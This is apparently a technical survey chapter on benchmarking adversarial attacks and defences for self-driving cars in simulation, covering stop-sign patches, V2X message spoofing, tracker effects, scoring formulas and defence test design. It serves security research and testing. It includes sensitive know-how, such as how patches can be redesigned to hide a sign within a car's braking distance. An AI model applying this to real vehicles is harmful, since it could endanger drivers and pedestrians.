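The extra logs were necessary because an agent also has rules that can override its neural network. If the network's predicted path points too far away from the next GPS waypoint, NEAT and TCP steer towards the waypoint instead. Nobody could tell from the car's movement alone whether a patch had failed to fool the network, or had fooled it but a rule had overridden the result.

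In *AD$^2$*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two other agents, Transfuser and InterFuser, by altering only their camera images, at every time step, every fourth step or every eleventh. They could also add their defence from outside, without access to the agent's internal calculations, because it compares the overlapping views of three cameras and each set of images with the previous one.

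The Leaderboard's code is less convenient for anyone who wants to design their own scenes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2025) point out in *PCLA* that users can set the number of other vehicles but not where each one starts or goes. Each Leaderboard version is also tied to a particular version of CARLA.

The user gives PCLA an agent's name, a route, a vehicle and a connection to CARLA. PCLA then attaches the right sensors and returns the agent's next command, which the user's own program can record before applying it to the car. Changing the agent's name switches the target, which makes it easy to try one attack on many agents.

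PCLA had nine agents at its release. The README of *PCLA* now lists 36 from 15 projects, plus 27 versions from repeated training runs. The developers also published the trained weights as *PCLA (2025)*, a 14.5-gigabyte file with a checksum that other groups can use to confirm they have the same models.

Testers who use PCLA still need runs without an attack, because an agent trained in an older version of CARLA may drive worse in a newer one. If they use Leaderboard scores, they should also record the Leaderboard version, because the CARLA team changed the penalty formula in March 2025 and advises against comparing results from before and after the change.

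The main weakness of borrowed agents is that they differ from the systems in commercial cars. Wong and colleagues say they know of no deployed system that uses any of the agents they attacked.

### False messages between vehicles

Cars can also receive false information by radio. In vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X, vehicles and roadside equipment exchange short messages about traffic. The European standards define several kinds, including cooperative awareness messages, which give the sender's position, speed and heading, and messages that warn of hazards such as emergency braking. A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but an authorised sender can still report a false speed.

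Testing such attacks requires simulating the radio network as well as the traffic. *VaN3Twin* (Pegurri, Gasco and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source platform for this. A traffic simulator, SUMO or CARLA, moves the vehicles, and the network simulator ns-3 handles the messages. A third program traces how radio waves travel around buildings and other vehicles. Researchers can replace any of these modules.

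*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, November 2026) adds 76 configurable attack profiles to VaN3Twin. Before a run, the user writes a plan specifying which vehicles attack, how and when. During the run, the attacking vehicles change, repeat, invent or withhold messages. Their messages pass through the same simulated network as those from other vehicles.

Three applications in the receiving vehicles can respond. One adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead, one reacts to emergency-braking warnings, and one is meant to prevent collisions at junctions. If they output different speeds, a program called the arbiter selects one by priority, with emergency braking first. SUMO then moves the car, and the car's later messages report its new position and speed.

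Gaber and colleagues ran the same hour of simulated traffic eleven times: once without attacks, once with each of nine groups of profiles, and once with all nine together. Of the 1,870 vehicles, 374 were attackers and another 150 could react to messages. In the table, a speed request is a "linked request" if an application based it on an attacked message and the arbiter selected it. A collision is a "linked collision" if at least one of the vehicles involved was following such a request.

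| Attack group | Profiles | Linked requests | All collisions | Linked collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 5 | 33 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 7 | 3,925 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 6 | 1,125 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and turning rate | 19 | 221 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 18 | 1,194 | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed messages | 3 | 229 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding | 3 | 1,316 | 65 | 0 |
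| False identities | 7 | 1,073 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on safety applications | 8 | 211 | 60 | 1 |
| All groups | 76 | 514 | 66 | 7 |

All 76 profiles ran. One only withholds messages, and messages from the other 75 reached other vehicles. Readers can also follow single attacks in the logs. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind it accelerated in response and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. In another, a false report made one car start moving, and that car's truthful messages then caused a second car to accelerate.

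The collision totals are weaker evidence. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario and one fixed set of random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random choices. Small differences, such as 60 or 75 collisions against 66, may therefore be due to chance. The increase to 105 in the speed group is more convincing, although only 17 of those collisions were linked to an attacked message. Some of the others may have been indirect effects.

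Repeating the experiment would help, but each run took three to four hours. Ten repetitions of all eleven cases would take about two weeks or more on one machine.

The attacks are also less varied than the number of profiles suggests, since 37 of the 76 concern heading, turning rate or vehicle size. The emergency-braking application was barely tested, with seven linked requests in total. None of the profiles falsified the messages that vehicles exchanged about objects their sensors had detected.

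Message security was switched off, and no software looked for suspicious messages. SUMO's check for a safe following speed was also off while one of the applications controlled a car. A real car with a working radar might have braked, so these results are better evidence about the applications than about complete vehicles.

The framework's public dataset contains the vehicles' true movements, the messages they sent and received, attack labels, and the resulting decisions and collisions. *VeReMi NextGen* (2026) is also useful for comparing programs that detect false messages, but it adds its 15 types of attack to messages that were already recorded, so no vehicle in the dataset reacts to the attacks.

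### Writing the scenario file

Whichever stack the builder chooses, the scenario file should contain everything another group needs to repeat the run. This hypothetical example tests a printed pattern on a stop sign:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Software | Exact versions of the simulator, driving stack and model weights |
| Map | A straight town road that leads to a stop sign |
| Start position | Centre of the lane, 90 m before the stop line |
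| Speed | 20 mph |
| Weather and light | Dry, clear, noon |
| Other traffic | One parked car at a fixed position; no pedestrians |
| Time step | 0.05 s; the simulator waits for the driving stack |
| Random seeds | 1 to 10, with one run for each |
| Attack window | The whole run, because a printed pattern is always there |
| Stop conditions | The car stands still for 3 s, passes the line by 10 m or hits something, or 40 s have passed |
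| Logs | For every step: the picture the detector received, its detections, the tracker's list, the plan, the commands, and the car's true position and speed |

A sensor attack would instead need a start time and an end time. The builder should use the same ten seeds for runs with an ordinary sign, a random pattern and the attack pattern, so that each attack run has a matching run without the attack.

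The time-step entry keeps a slow computer from changing the result, which can happen because the simulator normally keeps running while the driving stack calculates. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the stack to finish. CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* advises combining this mode with a fixed time step, because otherwise the physics program tries to simulate all the waiting time at once. Repeatable traffic also requires setting a seed and putting CARLA's traffic software in synchronous mode, according to CARLA's *What better way to round off the year than with the release* (2020).

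Even then, two runs with the same file may differ. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even when the seed stays the same. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that vehicles or pedestrians strayed up to 0.59 metres from their average path in repeated CARLA runs. That is about two-thirds of the 0.895 metres that counts as leaving the road in the GPS example. The variation was acceptable only when the computer used no more than 75 per cent of its capacity and each run ended at the first collision.

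These measurements come from older versions of CARLA, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes significant randomness in commonly used simulators. Builders should therefore repeat each scenario and report how much the results vary. Shen and colleagues averaged ten runs per configuration.

### Build errors that look like results

A mistake in the testbed can make a useless attack look successful or a vulnerable component look safe. The simplest mistake is to set up an attack that never reaches its target. In the Autoware testbed, for example, camera images go straight from a general ROS bridge to Autoware and bypass the bridge that Kaljavesi and colleagues wrote. A sensor plug-in attached to the bypassed bridge would never affect the images. The car would drive normally, and the log would record a failed attack.

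To rule this out, the builder can save the pictures as the detector receives them and check them for the attack. A cruder test is to have the plug-in turn every picture black. If the detector still finds the sign, the plug-in is in the wrong place. Gaber and colleagues did an equivalent check for radio messages, matching every message received to one that a vehicle had sent.

The table lists this error and six others.

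| Error | False result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack does not reach the component | The component seems robust | Save the component's input; try a black picture |
| The bridge converts data or commands wrongly | The car leaves its lane and the attack gets the credit | Run without an attack; place an object at a known position and see where the stack locates it |
| The stack has switched itself off | A stationary car counts as a safe stop | Log the stack's status; require the car to reach its set speed first |
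| Commands arrive late or more than once | The car reacts late, as if the attack had confused it | Compare the time stamps of pictures and commands |
| Some traffic fails to appear | An easier road looks like a better defence | Count the vehicles and pedestrians and log their positions |
| The scoring program has the wrong stop line | Safe stops count as violations, or the reverse | Score one scripted run that stops and one that does not |
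| The simulator waits for a slow defence | The defence seems fast enough for a real car | Measure its processing time for each picture |

By default, the Leaderboard guards against one of these errors by ignoring ROS commands with old or repeated time stamps. But CARLA does not record how many vehicles and pedestrians it managed to place, so the builder has to count them to check for missing traffic.

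The last error is a side effect of synchronous mode. If a defence needs 0.2 seconds to process each picture, the simulator pauses until it finishes, so the simulated car loses no time. A real car at 20 miles an hour would travel 1.8 metres in that time. A builder can include this delay by holding back each command in the simulation for as long as the car's own computer would take to produce it.

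## Scoring an attack by what the vehicle does

Suppose that in a test run the detector misses the stop sign in 80 of 100 frames, but the car still stops at the line. The attack has largely succeeded at fooling the detector but failed to make the car run the sign. A benchmark needs a separate score for each goal.

### Scoring the detector

The usual component-level score is frame-wise success:

- Frame-wise success = frames in which the detector misses the object / all frames in the chosen distance range

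The 80 misses above give 80 per cent. The order of the misses matters too, because 80 in a row are more dangerous than a repeating pattern of four misses and one detection. An attack paper called *Seeing Isn't Believing* therefore introduced a second score, which Shen and colleagues also use:

- Best success over n consecutive frames = the most misses in any n consecutive frames / n

With n set to 50 frames, the unbroken series scores 100 per cent and the repeating pattern still scores 80 per cent. The original paper set n to 100, but Shen and colleagues chose 50 because most of their simulated runs ended within 100 frames.

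Both scores can overstate an attack's effect, because detectors also miss distant signs that are unaltered. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed real stop signs from nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres and ran several detectors on the video. One published patch hid the sign from the detector YOLOv2 in 71.2 per cent of frames, averaged over the nine bands. But YOLOv2 never detected the ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away, and it missed that sign in 66.4 per cent of frames, averaged in the same way. The patch therefore added only about five percentage points.

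A fairer formula counts only the detections that the attack removes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, use this version:

- Relative attack success = (detections without the attack − detections with it) / detections without the attack

Applied to the YOLOv2 figures, with equal weight for each band, it gives about 14 per cent instead of 71.

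Even this formula can overstate an attack's success, because any large patch covers part of the object. In one simulated town, Li and colleagues found that a random patch removed 75 per cent of a detector's vehicle detections and an optimised patch removed 87 per cent, so most of the effect came from having a patch at all.

### Scoring the car

System-level scores usually count runs instead of frames:

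- Violation rate = runs in which the car breaks the rule / all runs
- Violation distance = how far the car travels past the stop line
- Collision rate = runs with a collision / all runs
- Route completion = distance driven along the route / length of the route

Shen and colleagues also record a stopping rate, because a car can stop and still break the rule, for example by halting two metres past the line. If the car never stops, they set the violation distance to infinity.

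The score has to match the attacker's goal. An attack that strands a car in the middle of the road may cause no collision and break no traffic rule, so it shows up only in route completion. Li and colleagues group system-level scores into safety (such as collision rate), functionality (such as route completion) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). A benchmark that covers several kinds of attack will need at least safety and functionality scores.

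Two papers can also use the same name for different measurements. In *Off the Rails*, the collision rate counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault, and it is calculated from the path a network plans for a recorded scene. The attack raised this rate to as much as 50.7 per cent. In a closed-loop test, the network might have corrected its plan after receiving the next picture, or the error might have grown, so this rate is not comparable with a collision rate from a full simulation.

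Wang, Luo and colleagues average their violation rates only over the cases in which the car never ran an ordinary stop sign, so that the car's own mistakes don't count towards the score.

### The PASS stop-sign study

Shen and colleagues used PASS to find out whether published stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They picked three that put a pattern on the sign to hide it from the detector: ShapeShifter, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) and *Seeing Isn't Believing* (SIB). The simulated car approached a junction on a straight urban road at 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 mph, at sunrise, noon or sunset, in sunny, cloudy or rainy weather. This gave 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. The detailed results cover all five speeds for a sunny noon, and the other light and weather conditions at 25 mph.

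They first checked that they had reproduced the attacks correctly. They ran ShapeShifter using its developers' released code, and the attack worked at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, compared with 11 in the original paper. They wrote their own version of RP2, which hid the sign in 66.4 per cent of frames, close to the published 63.5 per cent.

Shen and colleagues could not reproduce SIB, which had no public code, so they made the simulated detector miss the sign at the rates SIB's developers had reported, which ranged from 32 to 94 per cent depending on distance. The SIB result is therefore calculated from published numbers, and light and weather could not affect it.

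| Attack | Frame-wise success within 20 m | Best success over 50 frames | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | 79–90% | 97–100% | Up to 100% at 10 mph; 0% at 15–30 mph |
| RP2 | 39–57% | 50–100% | 0% |
| SIB (sampled) | 29–74% | 47–100% | 0% |

Shen and colleagues describe all three attacks as very effective at the component level. That is true of ShapeShifter, but RP2 reached 100 per cent over 50 frames only at 10 mph, and SIB scored close to 100 per cent at most speeds but only 47 per cent at 15 mph. Within 20 metres, the detector still detected the sign in at least a quarter of frames under both RP2 and SIB, so their failure to make the car run the sign is less surprising than that description suggests.

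At 15 mph and above, ShapeShifter hid the stop sign in almost every frame within 10 metres, but the car still stopped in every run. At 10 mph, the car drove past the sign in every run with two versions of the driving pipeline. It stopped in every run with the third version, which also has the stop sign stored in its map.

The zero for SIB is weaker evidence. The description suggests that the program decides separately for each frame whether the detector misses the sign. If so, it breaks up long runs of misses wherever the published rate is below 100 per cent. A real patch may fail for a second when sunlight hits it and then work for two, which could be long enough for the car's software to discard the sign.

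### How the tracker saved the car

The car stopped because its tracker was still tracking the sign. Speed matters because a faster car takes fewer pictures over the same distance. As a simplified example, suppose a patch hides the sign perfectly within the last 10 metres, the camera takes 20 pictures a second, and the car keeps a constant speed. At 10 mph, the car covers the 10 metres in 2.2 seconds and takes about 45 pictures. At 30 mph, it takes only 15. A tracker that drops an object after 40 consecutive misses will lose the sign in the slow car but not in the fast one.

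The PASS study used the same frame rate and tracker limit. In the study, however, the car brakes when it gets close enough to a sign on the tracker's list. To prevent this, the attack has to remove the sign from the list before the braking point. The 40 misses take two seconds, so the patch must start working at this distance:

- Distance needed = braking distance + 2 seconds × speed

The table applies the formula to the planner's deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared.

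| Speed | Frames in the last 10 m at constant speed | Braking distance | Patch must hide the sign from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 45 | 3 m | 12 m |
| 15 mph | 30 | 7 m | 20 m |
| 20 mph | 22 | 12 m | 30 m |
| 25 mph | 18 | 18 m | 41 m |
| 30 mph | 15 | 26 m | 53 m |

These distances are only a guide. The planner also speeds up again if the tracker drops the sign while the car is braking, so a series of misses that starts slightly later can still succeed. But the table fits the ShapeShifter results well. The patch worked nearly all the time within 10 metres and less reliably further out. That was enough for the attack to succeed at 10 mph, but too late at every higher speed.

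### The invisible truck

Players in the first AutoDriving CTF faced the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe its "invisible truck" challenge, in which teams designed a patch for the side of a truck and scored if the self-driving car failed to notice the truck and crashed into it. The car had a detector and a tracker.

One team submitted a simple drawing, which did not fool the detector. Another team's patch hid the truck in more than 60 per cent of frames, but the tracker filled the gaps and the car did not crash. Only a few patches hid the truck long enough to cause a collision.

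Suppose that a tracker drops an object after 40 misses in a row, as in the stop-sign study, and that each frame is independent of the others. If an attack succeeds in 60 per cent of frames, the chance that it causes 40 misses in a given run of 40 frames is 0.6 to the power of 40, or about one in 750 million. The chance is 1.5 per cent at 90 per cent success per frame, and 45 per cent at 98 per cent. Real misses come in clusters, which improves the attacker's chances, but Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that even 98 per cent may not be enough to affect tracking.

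The challenge is a good model for a contest because players see directly whether the vehicle crashes. As a benchmark, it would need more detailed scoring, since a pass-or-fail result gives both the drawing and the much better patch a zero.

### Hiding the sign where it matters

Wang, Luo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the PASS study, repeated the stop-sign test at higher speeds. They took five combinations of published attack and detector, measured the detection rates from their video, and fed those rates into a simulated car at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The attacks hid the sign in about 45 per cent of frames on average, but the car never crossed the stop line.

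They then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances between where the detector first picks up the sign and where the car must brake. Earlier attacks had treated all distances as equally important, including the last few metres, where it is too late to stop. The redesign also accounted for how the sign's apparent size changes as the camera approaches. On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

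| Attack and detector | Speed | Average frame-wise success | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2, original | 25 mph | 71.2% | 0% |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, only the sign sizes corrected | 25 mph | 74.2% | 90% |
| RP2 on YOLOv2, full redesign | 25 mph | 87.8% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, original | 35 mph | 41.0% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLOv5, full redesign | 35 mph | 62.3% | 100% |

The first two rows are perhaps the best argument against ranking attacks by an average over frames. Their averages differ by three percentage points, but one patch never worked and the other worked in nine runs out of ten. The redesigned FTE patch also has a lower average than the original RP2 patch, though the two attacked different detectors at different speeds.

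The zeros for the original attacks come from the same kind of sampling as the SIB result, so they may make the car look somewhat safer than it is. The redesigned patches' successes are more convincing, because they occurred even though random sampling tends to break up a series of misses.

The group also tested a printed T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian. The original design had an average collision rate of about 47 per cent, and the redesign raised it to 82 per cent. Against one detector, the original shirt caused no collisions at 25 mph but caused them in 80 per cent of runs at 35 mph. Higher speed helped this attack, whereas ShapeShifter had succeeded only at the lowest speed. A benchmark that uses a single speed could therefore easily rank two attacks in the wrong order. The published table has no results for an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these pedestrians the car would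 have hit anyway.

### Cars that remember a sign until they pass it

The memory in cars on sale may last longer than any of these trackers' limits. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against models the attacker could not inspect.

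One likely reason is that the cars remember a detected sign until they have driven past it, however long that takes. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To make the car see a sign that is not there, one success is enough. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, a simple version of the two scores is:

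- Success at hiding a sign = p to the power of m
- Success at faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p) to the power of m

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working at each of ten moments, hiding, which must work every time, succeeds in about one attempt in a thousand, while faking, which must work only once, fails in about one in a thousand. Wang, Xie and colleagues developed more detailed scores on this principle. When they rescored earlier attacks, success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell in some cases to 6.6 per cent or less, even though the attacker knew the model's weights.

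They measured success by whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. This is closer to a system-level result than counting frames, but it does not show whether any of the cars would have braked.

### When control rules overrule the model

Parts other than the tracker can also absorb an error. Wong and colleagues tested patches on the agents NEAT, TCP and Rails in one CARLA town, trying to make the car stop for no reason or leave its lane.

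The stopping attack clearly worked on all three agents. The patch lay on a straight road, and each car halted and failed to complete its route. With TCP, the group ran the test three times and got the same result each time, while a patch of random noise did not stop the car. The group had switched off the simulated lighting on the patch, which made the attack easier.

The steering attack at first failed everywhere. The patch was supposed to send the car into the opposing lane on the straight road and make it drive straight on at a right-hand bend. In TCP and NEAT, the patch changed the network's intended direction but hardly changed the steering command, because the agents' GPS rules overrode the network.

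Wong and colleagues then switched off TCP's rules, and the same patches made the car leave its lane. NEAT's car stayed in its lane even with the rules off, probably because the controller that turns the planned path into steering smoothed out the error. To check this explanation, they bypassed the network and fed the agents a constant command to turn left. The cars left their lanes only when the rules were off.

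This is a useful way to investigate a failed attack. The component-level records show that the networks did not resist the patches, although a system-level score of zero would have suggested that they did. The extra runs identify the part that prevented the accident. Wong and colleagues also calculate that TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible at 30 per cent or more of the locations in that town, so an attack's success rate there depends heavily on which locations the tester picks.

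The evidence covers two locations and three agents that rely on camera images without lidar. Newer agents increasingly combine the two.

### Two pedestrians and a flower

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a car stop for a stop sign that did not exist. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and printed the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts. One shirt was too small to have much effect, so they also split the picture between two pedestrians who lined up from the camera's point of view. The pedestrians either stood still or walked alongside the car.

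They first had to find an agent that obeys stop signs, because a violation rate measured with any other agent would have been poor evidence of the attack's effect. Of the agents PCLA offered, only Simlingo stopped when there was a sign and drove on when there was none. The group suspects that the others failed because the CARLA Leaderboard's scoring penalises running a stop sign relatively lightly.

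An attack counted as successful if the car came to a complete stop while the agent was reporting a stop sign. Each setting had ten runs.

| Shirts | One pedestrian, still or walking | Two, standing still | Two, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with hidden pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The paper concludes that the attack needs both cooperation and movement. The results support this, since five stops in ten runs against none is unlikely to be chance. Walking keeps the picture in the camera's view for longer, and the car had often slowed before it reached the junction.

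The hidden pattern stopped the car in five of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the plain flower and one of ten for ordinary shirts. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.65 for the hidden pattern against the plain flower and 0.14 against ordinary shirts, so either difference could easily be due to chance. The red flower and the two people walking beside the car may explain much of the effect.

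The component-level results support the same conclusion. On YOLOv5, the detector the group had used to design the hidden pattern, the pattern produced false stop signs in 32.6 per cent of tests, compared with 0.7 per cent for the plain flower. It lost that advantage on Simlingo, where the group divided the number of stop signs the agent reported by the number of pedestrians it reported. With two walking pedestrians, the hidden pattern scored 13.9 and the plain flower 25.6.

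This ratio is a poor score, though. With no pedestrians present, the agent still reported an average of six stop signs per run, apparently because it associates junctions with signs. It reported hardly any pedestrians, so the ratio was 15, higher than for the attack. The raw counts are easier to interpret. The agent reported 22.3 stop signs per run with the hidden pattern, 23.0 with the plain flower and 13.0 with ordinary shirts.

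### How many studies measure the vehicle

For a long time, few researchers measured what the car did. Shen and colleagues found that 16 of 63 attacks and defences (25.4 per cent) had been evaluated at the system level. For camera-based object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4 per cent. Surveys of neighbouring fields found system-level evaluations for 100 per cent of attacks on drones and 94 per cent of attacks on speech recognition. Hu and colleagues examined a slightly different set of 23 attacks on camera perception and found that 20 had been tested only on the component.

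These figures describe papers published up to about the beginning of 2022. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that system-level attack studies have grown quickly in number since then, and it adds 21 relevant papers. It collected only system-level attacks, so its total cannot provide a new percentage. There seems to be no later count on the same basis as the 25.4 per cent, and that figure is not a reliable description of current practice.

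### The case for reporting both scores

The obvious reason to put system-level scores first is that a missed frame harms nobody unless the car does something dangerous. The RP2 results also show that a researcher can improve a frame average without making an attack any more dangerous. Similarly, a defensive filter that helps the detector recognise a sign at three metres will raise the detector's average, but too late for the car to stop, which takes about 18 metres at 25 mph.

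A system-level score applies only to the stack tested, and changing a single setting can change it completely. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the original FTE patch at 35 mph with several trackers and two braking strengths, keeping the detector and the road the same.

| Tracker settings taken from | Misses before it forgets the sign | Violation rate, normal braking | Violation rate, hard braking |
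|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Autoware.AI | 5 | 50% | 0% |

With ten runs each, the difference between 20 and 50 per cent may be chance, but the fall from 50 to zero probably isn't. That fall comes from harder braking rather than any change in the detector. A car that brakes harder can start braking later, which gives the detector more time to find the sign at close range.

Both trackers also drop an undetected object far sooner than the one in the PASS study. If the PASS tracker had dropped the sign after six misses, the distance formula would use 0.3 seconds instead of two. At 15 mph, a patch would then have to hide the sign from about 9 metres instead of 20. ShapeShifter hid it in nearly every frame within 10 metres, so it would probably have made the car run the sign at 15 mph as well. The published zero is correct for that pipeline, but it does not reflect a serious weakness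 in the detector.

A patch like the one from the truck challenge would also look more dangerous. If each frame has a 60 per cent chance of being a miss, the chance that six particular frames are all misses is about 5 per cent, but a drive of several seconds contains many sets of six.

A car that passed the test could lose this protection in an ordinary software update. Developers have good reason to shorten a tracker's memory, since a long one also retains false detections and makes the car brake for objects that are not there. If they know only that the violation rate was zero, they won't know that the tracker compensated for a weak detector.

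A benchmark can avoid this by publishing both the frame-wise success for each distance band and the violation rate for at least two tracker settings. It would also give the frame-wise success of an ordinary object and a random pattern for comparison. For the FTE patch at 35 mph, the entry would list an average frame-wise success of 41 per cent and violation rates of 20, 50 and 0 per cent, with the tracker and braking strength used for each rate. A group with a different car could then look up the settings closest to its own.

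## Testing a defence so that others can repeat the result

In the stop-sign tests, the tracker kept the car from running the sign, although stopping attackers was not its purpose. Anyone who adds a purpose-built defence has to show how much protection it adds to what the car already had, and that it does not make ordinary driving worse.

Some defences help the car drive correctly during an attack, for example by making the detector harder to fool. Others only raise an alarm. Six of the nine defences that Shen and colleagues reviewed raised an alarm when one piece of information contradicted another or broke a physical rule. An alarm only protects people if the car responds to it, so the tester also has to specify the response, such as slowing down and pulling over.

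### Four conditions for every scenario

The tester runs each scenario in four conditions:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Can the car drive the route at all? | How much harm does the attack do? |
| Defence | Does the defence harm normal driving? | How much protection does the defence give? |

A defence can look strong only because the attack is weak, so the test includes a run of the attack without the defence. It also includes a run with the defence on a quiet road, because a defence that makes the car crawl can otherwise look safe.

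Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, ran all four conditions with a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk three metres. AI coding agents wrote both the attacks and the defences. The robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack, including eight with a defence switched on, so the defences seemed harmless. Of the 40 attacks, 30 stopped an undefended robot. The group then ran each attack three times against a defended robot. In the 90 runs using those 30 attacks, the defended robot reached its goal only 11 times.

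None of the other ten attacks had stopped the undefended robot, yet the defended robot failed in 16 of its 30 runs against them. Each attack had only one run without a defence, so some of the ten may have failed by chance. But a defence can also cause a failure by overreacting to an attack that would otherwise have done nothing. A benchmark should report results for such attacks, but Benaharon and colleagues leave these ten out of their scores, which hides the problem.

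The same group uses a simple formula for partial protection:

- Recovery = (result with attack and defence − result with attack alone) / (result with neither − result with attack alone)

If a car completes 100 per cent of its route normally, 20 per cent under attack and 60 per cent with the defence added, the recovery is 40 / 80, or one half. The formula is useless when the attack does almost no harm, because the denominator is close to zero.

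A full test goes as follows:

1. Freeze the software versions and the scenario files.
2. Choose the defence's settings with one set of attacks and scenarios, then freeze the defence too.
3. Run each test scenario in all four conditions with the same random seed, then repeat with other seeds.
4. Use an identical attack in both attacked conditions, with the same strength and start time.
5. Let an attacker who knows the defence redesign the attack, and run both attacked conditions again.
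6. Publish the outcome of every run, so that readers can see which scenarios changed.

### Separate attacks for tuning and testing

A defence trained on the attacks used to test it may only have learned to recognise them, so the test can miss failures against other attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 different patches. One defence, SAC, finds patches in an image and erases them. Against a patch design called AdvCloak, a detector protected by SAC scored only 4 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections. Retraining SAC on a wider collection of patches, which still did not include AdvCloak, raised the score to 71.

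Testers also have to choose the alarm threshold using the tuning set. If they try several thresholds on the test data and report the best result, they overstate the defence's performance. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) describe an alarm for false satellite positions that compares the movement those positions imply with the movement the car's other sensors measure. They chose its threshold on a separate validation set before running the test.

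Thresholds can also make it unfair to compare two detectors, because a more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms on normal drives. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), which covers intrusion detectors for a car's internal network, avoids this by setting every detector to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The detectors also learned only from manoeuvres other than the one they were tested on.

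### What to measure

| Measurement | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Blocked attacks | Count the scenarios in which the attack succeeds without the defence and fails with it |
| New successes | Count the scenarios in which the attack succeeds only with the defence |
| False alarms | Count the alarms per hour of driving without an attack |
| Delay | Time the gap between the start of the attack and the alarm, and between the alarm and the car's response |
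| Computing load | Measure processing time and memory on the kind of computer a car would carry |
| Harm to normal driving | Compare route completion, violations and journey time with and without the defence, when nobody attacks |

In the stop-sign trials of *RACF* (2026), a defence succeeds only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance, so braking too late counts as a failure.

Some defences need too much computation to use in a moving car. PAD, one of the best in the image tests by Zheng and colleagues, needs about 30 seconds per image. A car at 20 miles an hour travels almost 270 metres in that time. PAD also did worse on photographs of real printed patches, because it sometimes misclassified people as patches and removed them from the picture.

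The same comparison shows why a tester should directly measure how many attacks a defence prevents. NutNet prevented the most attacks, although it was only average at locating patches. NAPGuard located patches most accurately but prevented fewer attacks.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly everything in the table. Its defence randomly generates ten variants of the object detector for each picture and merges their results, on the theory that one patch will rarely fool all ten. The variants always run in continuous mode, while in on-demand mode they start only after a tracked object has abruptly vanished for three frames.

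| Measurement | No defence | Continuous mode | On-demand mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which a printed patch defeated detection of a real stop sign | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
| Detection accuracy on ordinary images (0 to 1) | 0.562 | 0.541 | Not measured |
| Processing time, as a multiple of the ordinary detector's | 1 | 13.1 | 1.03 normally, 5.1 under attack |

The first row comes from a vehicle driving at 20 km/h in a third-party security challenge. The row's percentages exactly match 22, 9 and 10 frames out of 29. If the sample was 29 frames, it covers three seconds of video.

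Wu and colleagues also tested whole drives in simulation. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h, with and without the defence. In the attack runs, they partly matched the patch's brightness to the surroundings, which weakens the patch. At the standard setting, the defence's continuous mode missed no stops, but its on-demand mode occasionally missed one at 40 km/h because the car took too few pictures of the sign to track it reliably. With a slightly closer match, the undefended car still missed more than half of its stops at that speed, while neither defended version missed any.

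On a small computer designed for vehicles and robots, the continuous mode processes only 5.4 frames a second. The main simulation assumed 20, so the group repeated the drives at lower rates. The continuous mode still missed no stops, even at five frames a second. The on-demand mode missed more stops at 40 km/h when it received ten or fewer frames a second. Unlike processing times alone, these extra drives show how the computing load affects the car's behaviour.

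### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs 45 scenarios, combining five speeds, three times of day and three kinds of weather. The attack succeeds in 30 of them without the defence and in 9 with it.

| | Attack succeeds with the defence | Attack fails with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds without the defence** | 7 | 23 |
| **Attack fails without the defence** | 2 | 13 |

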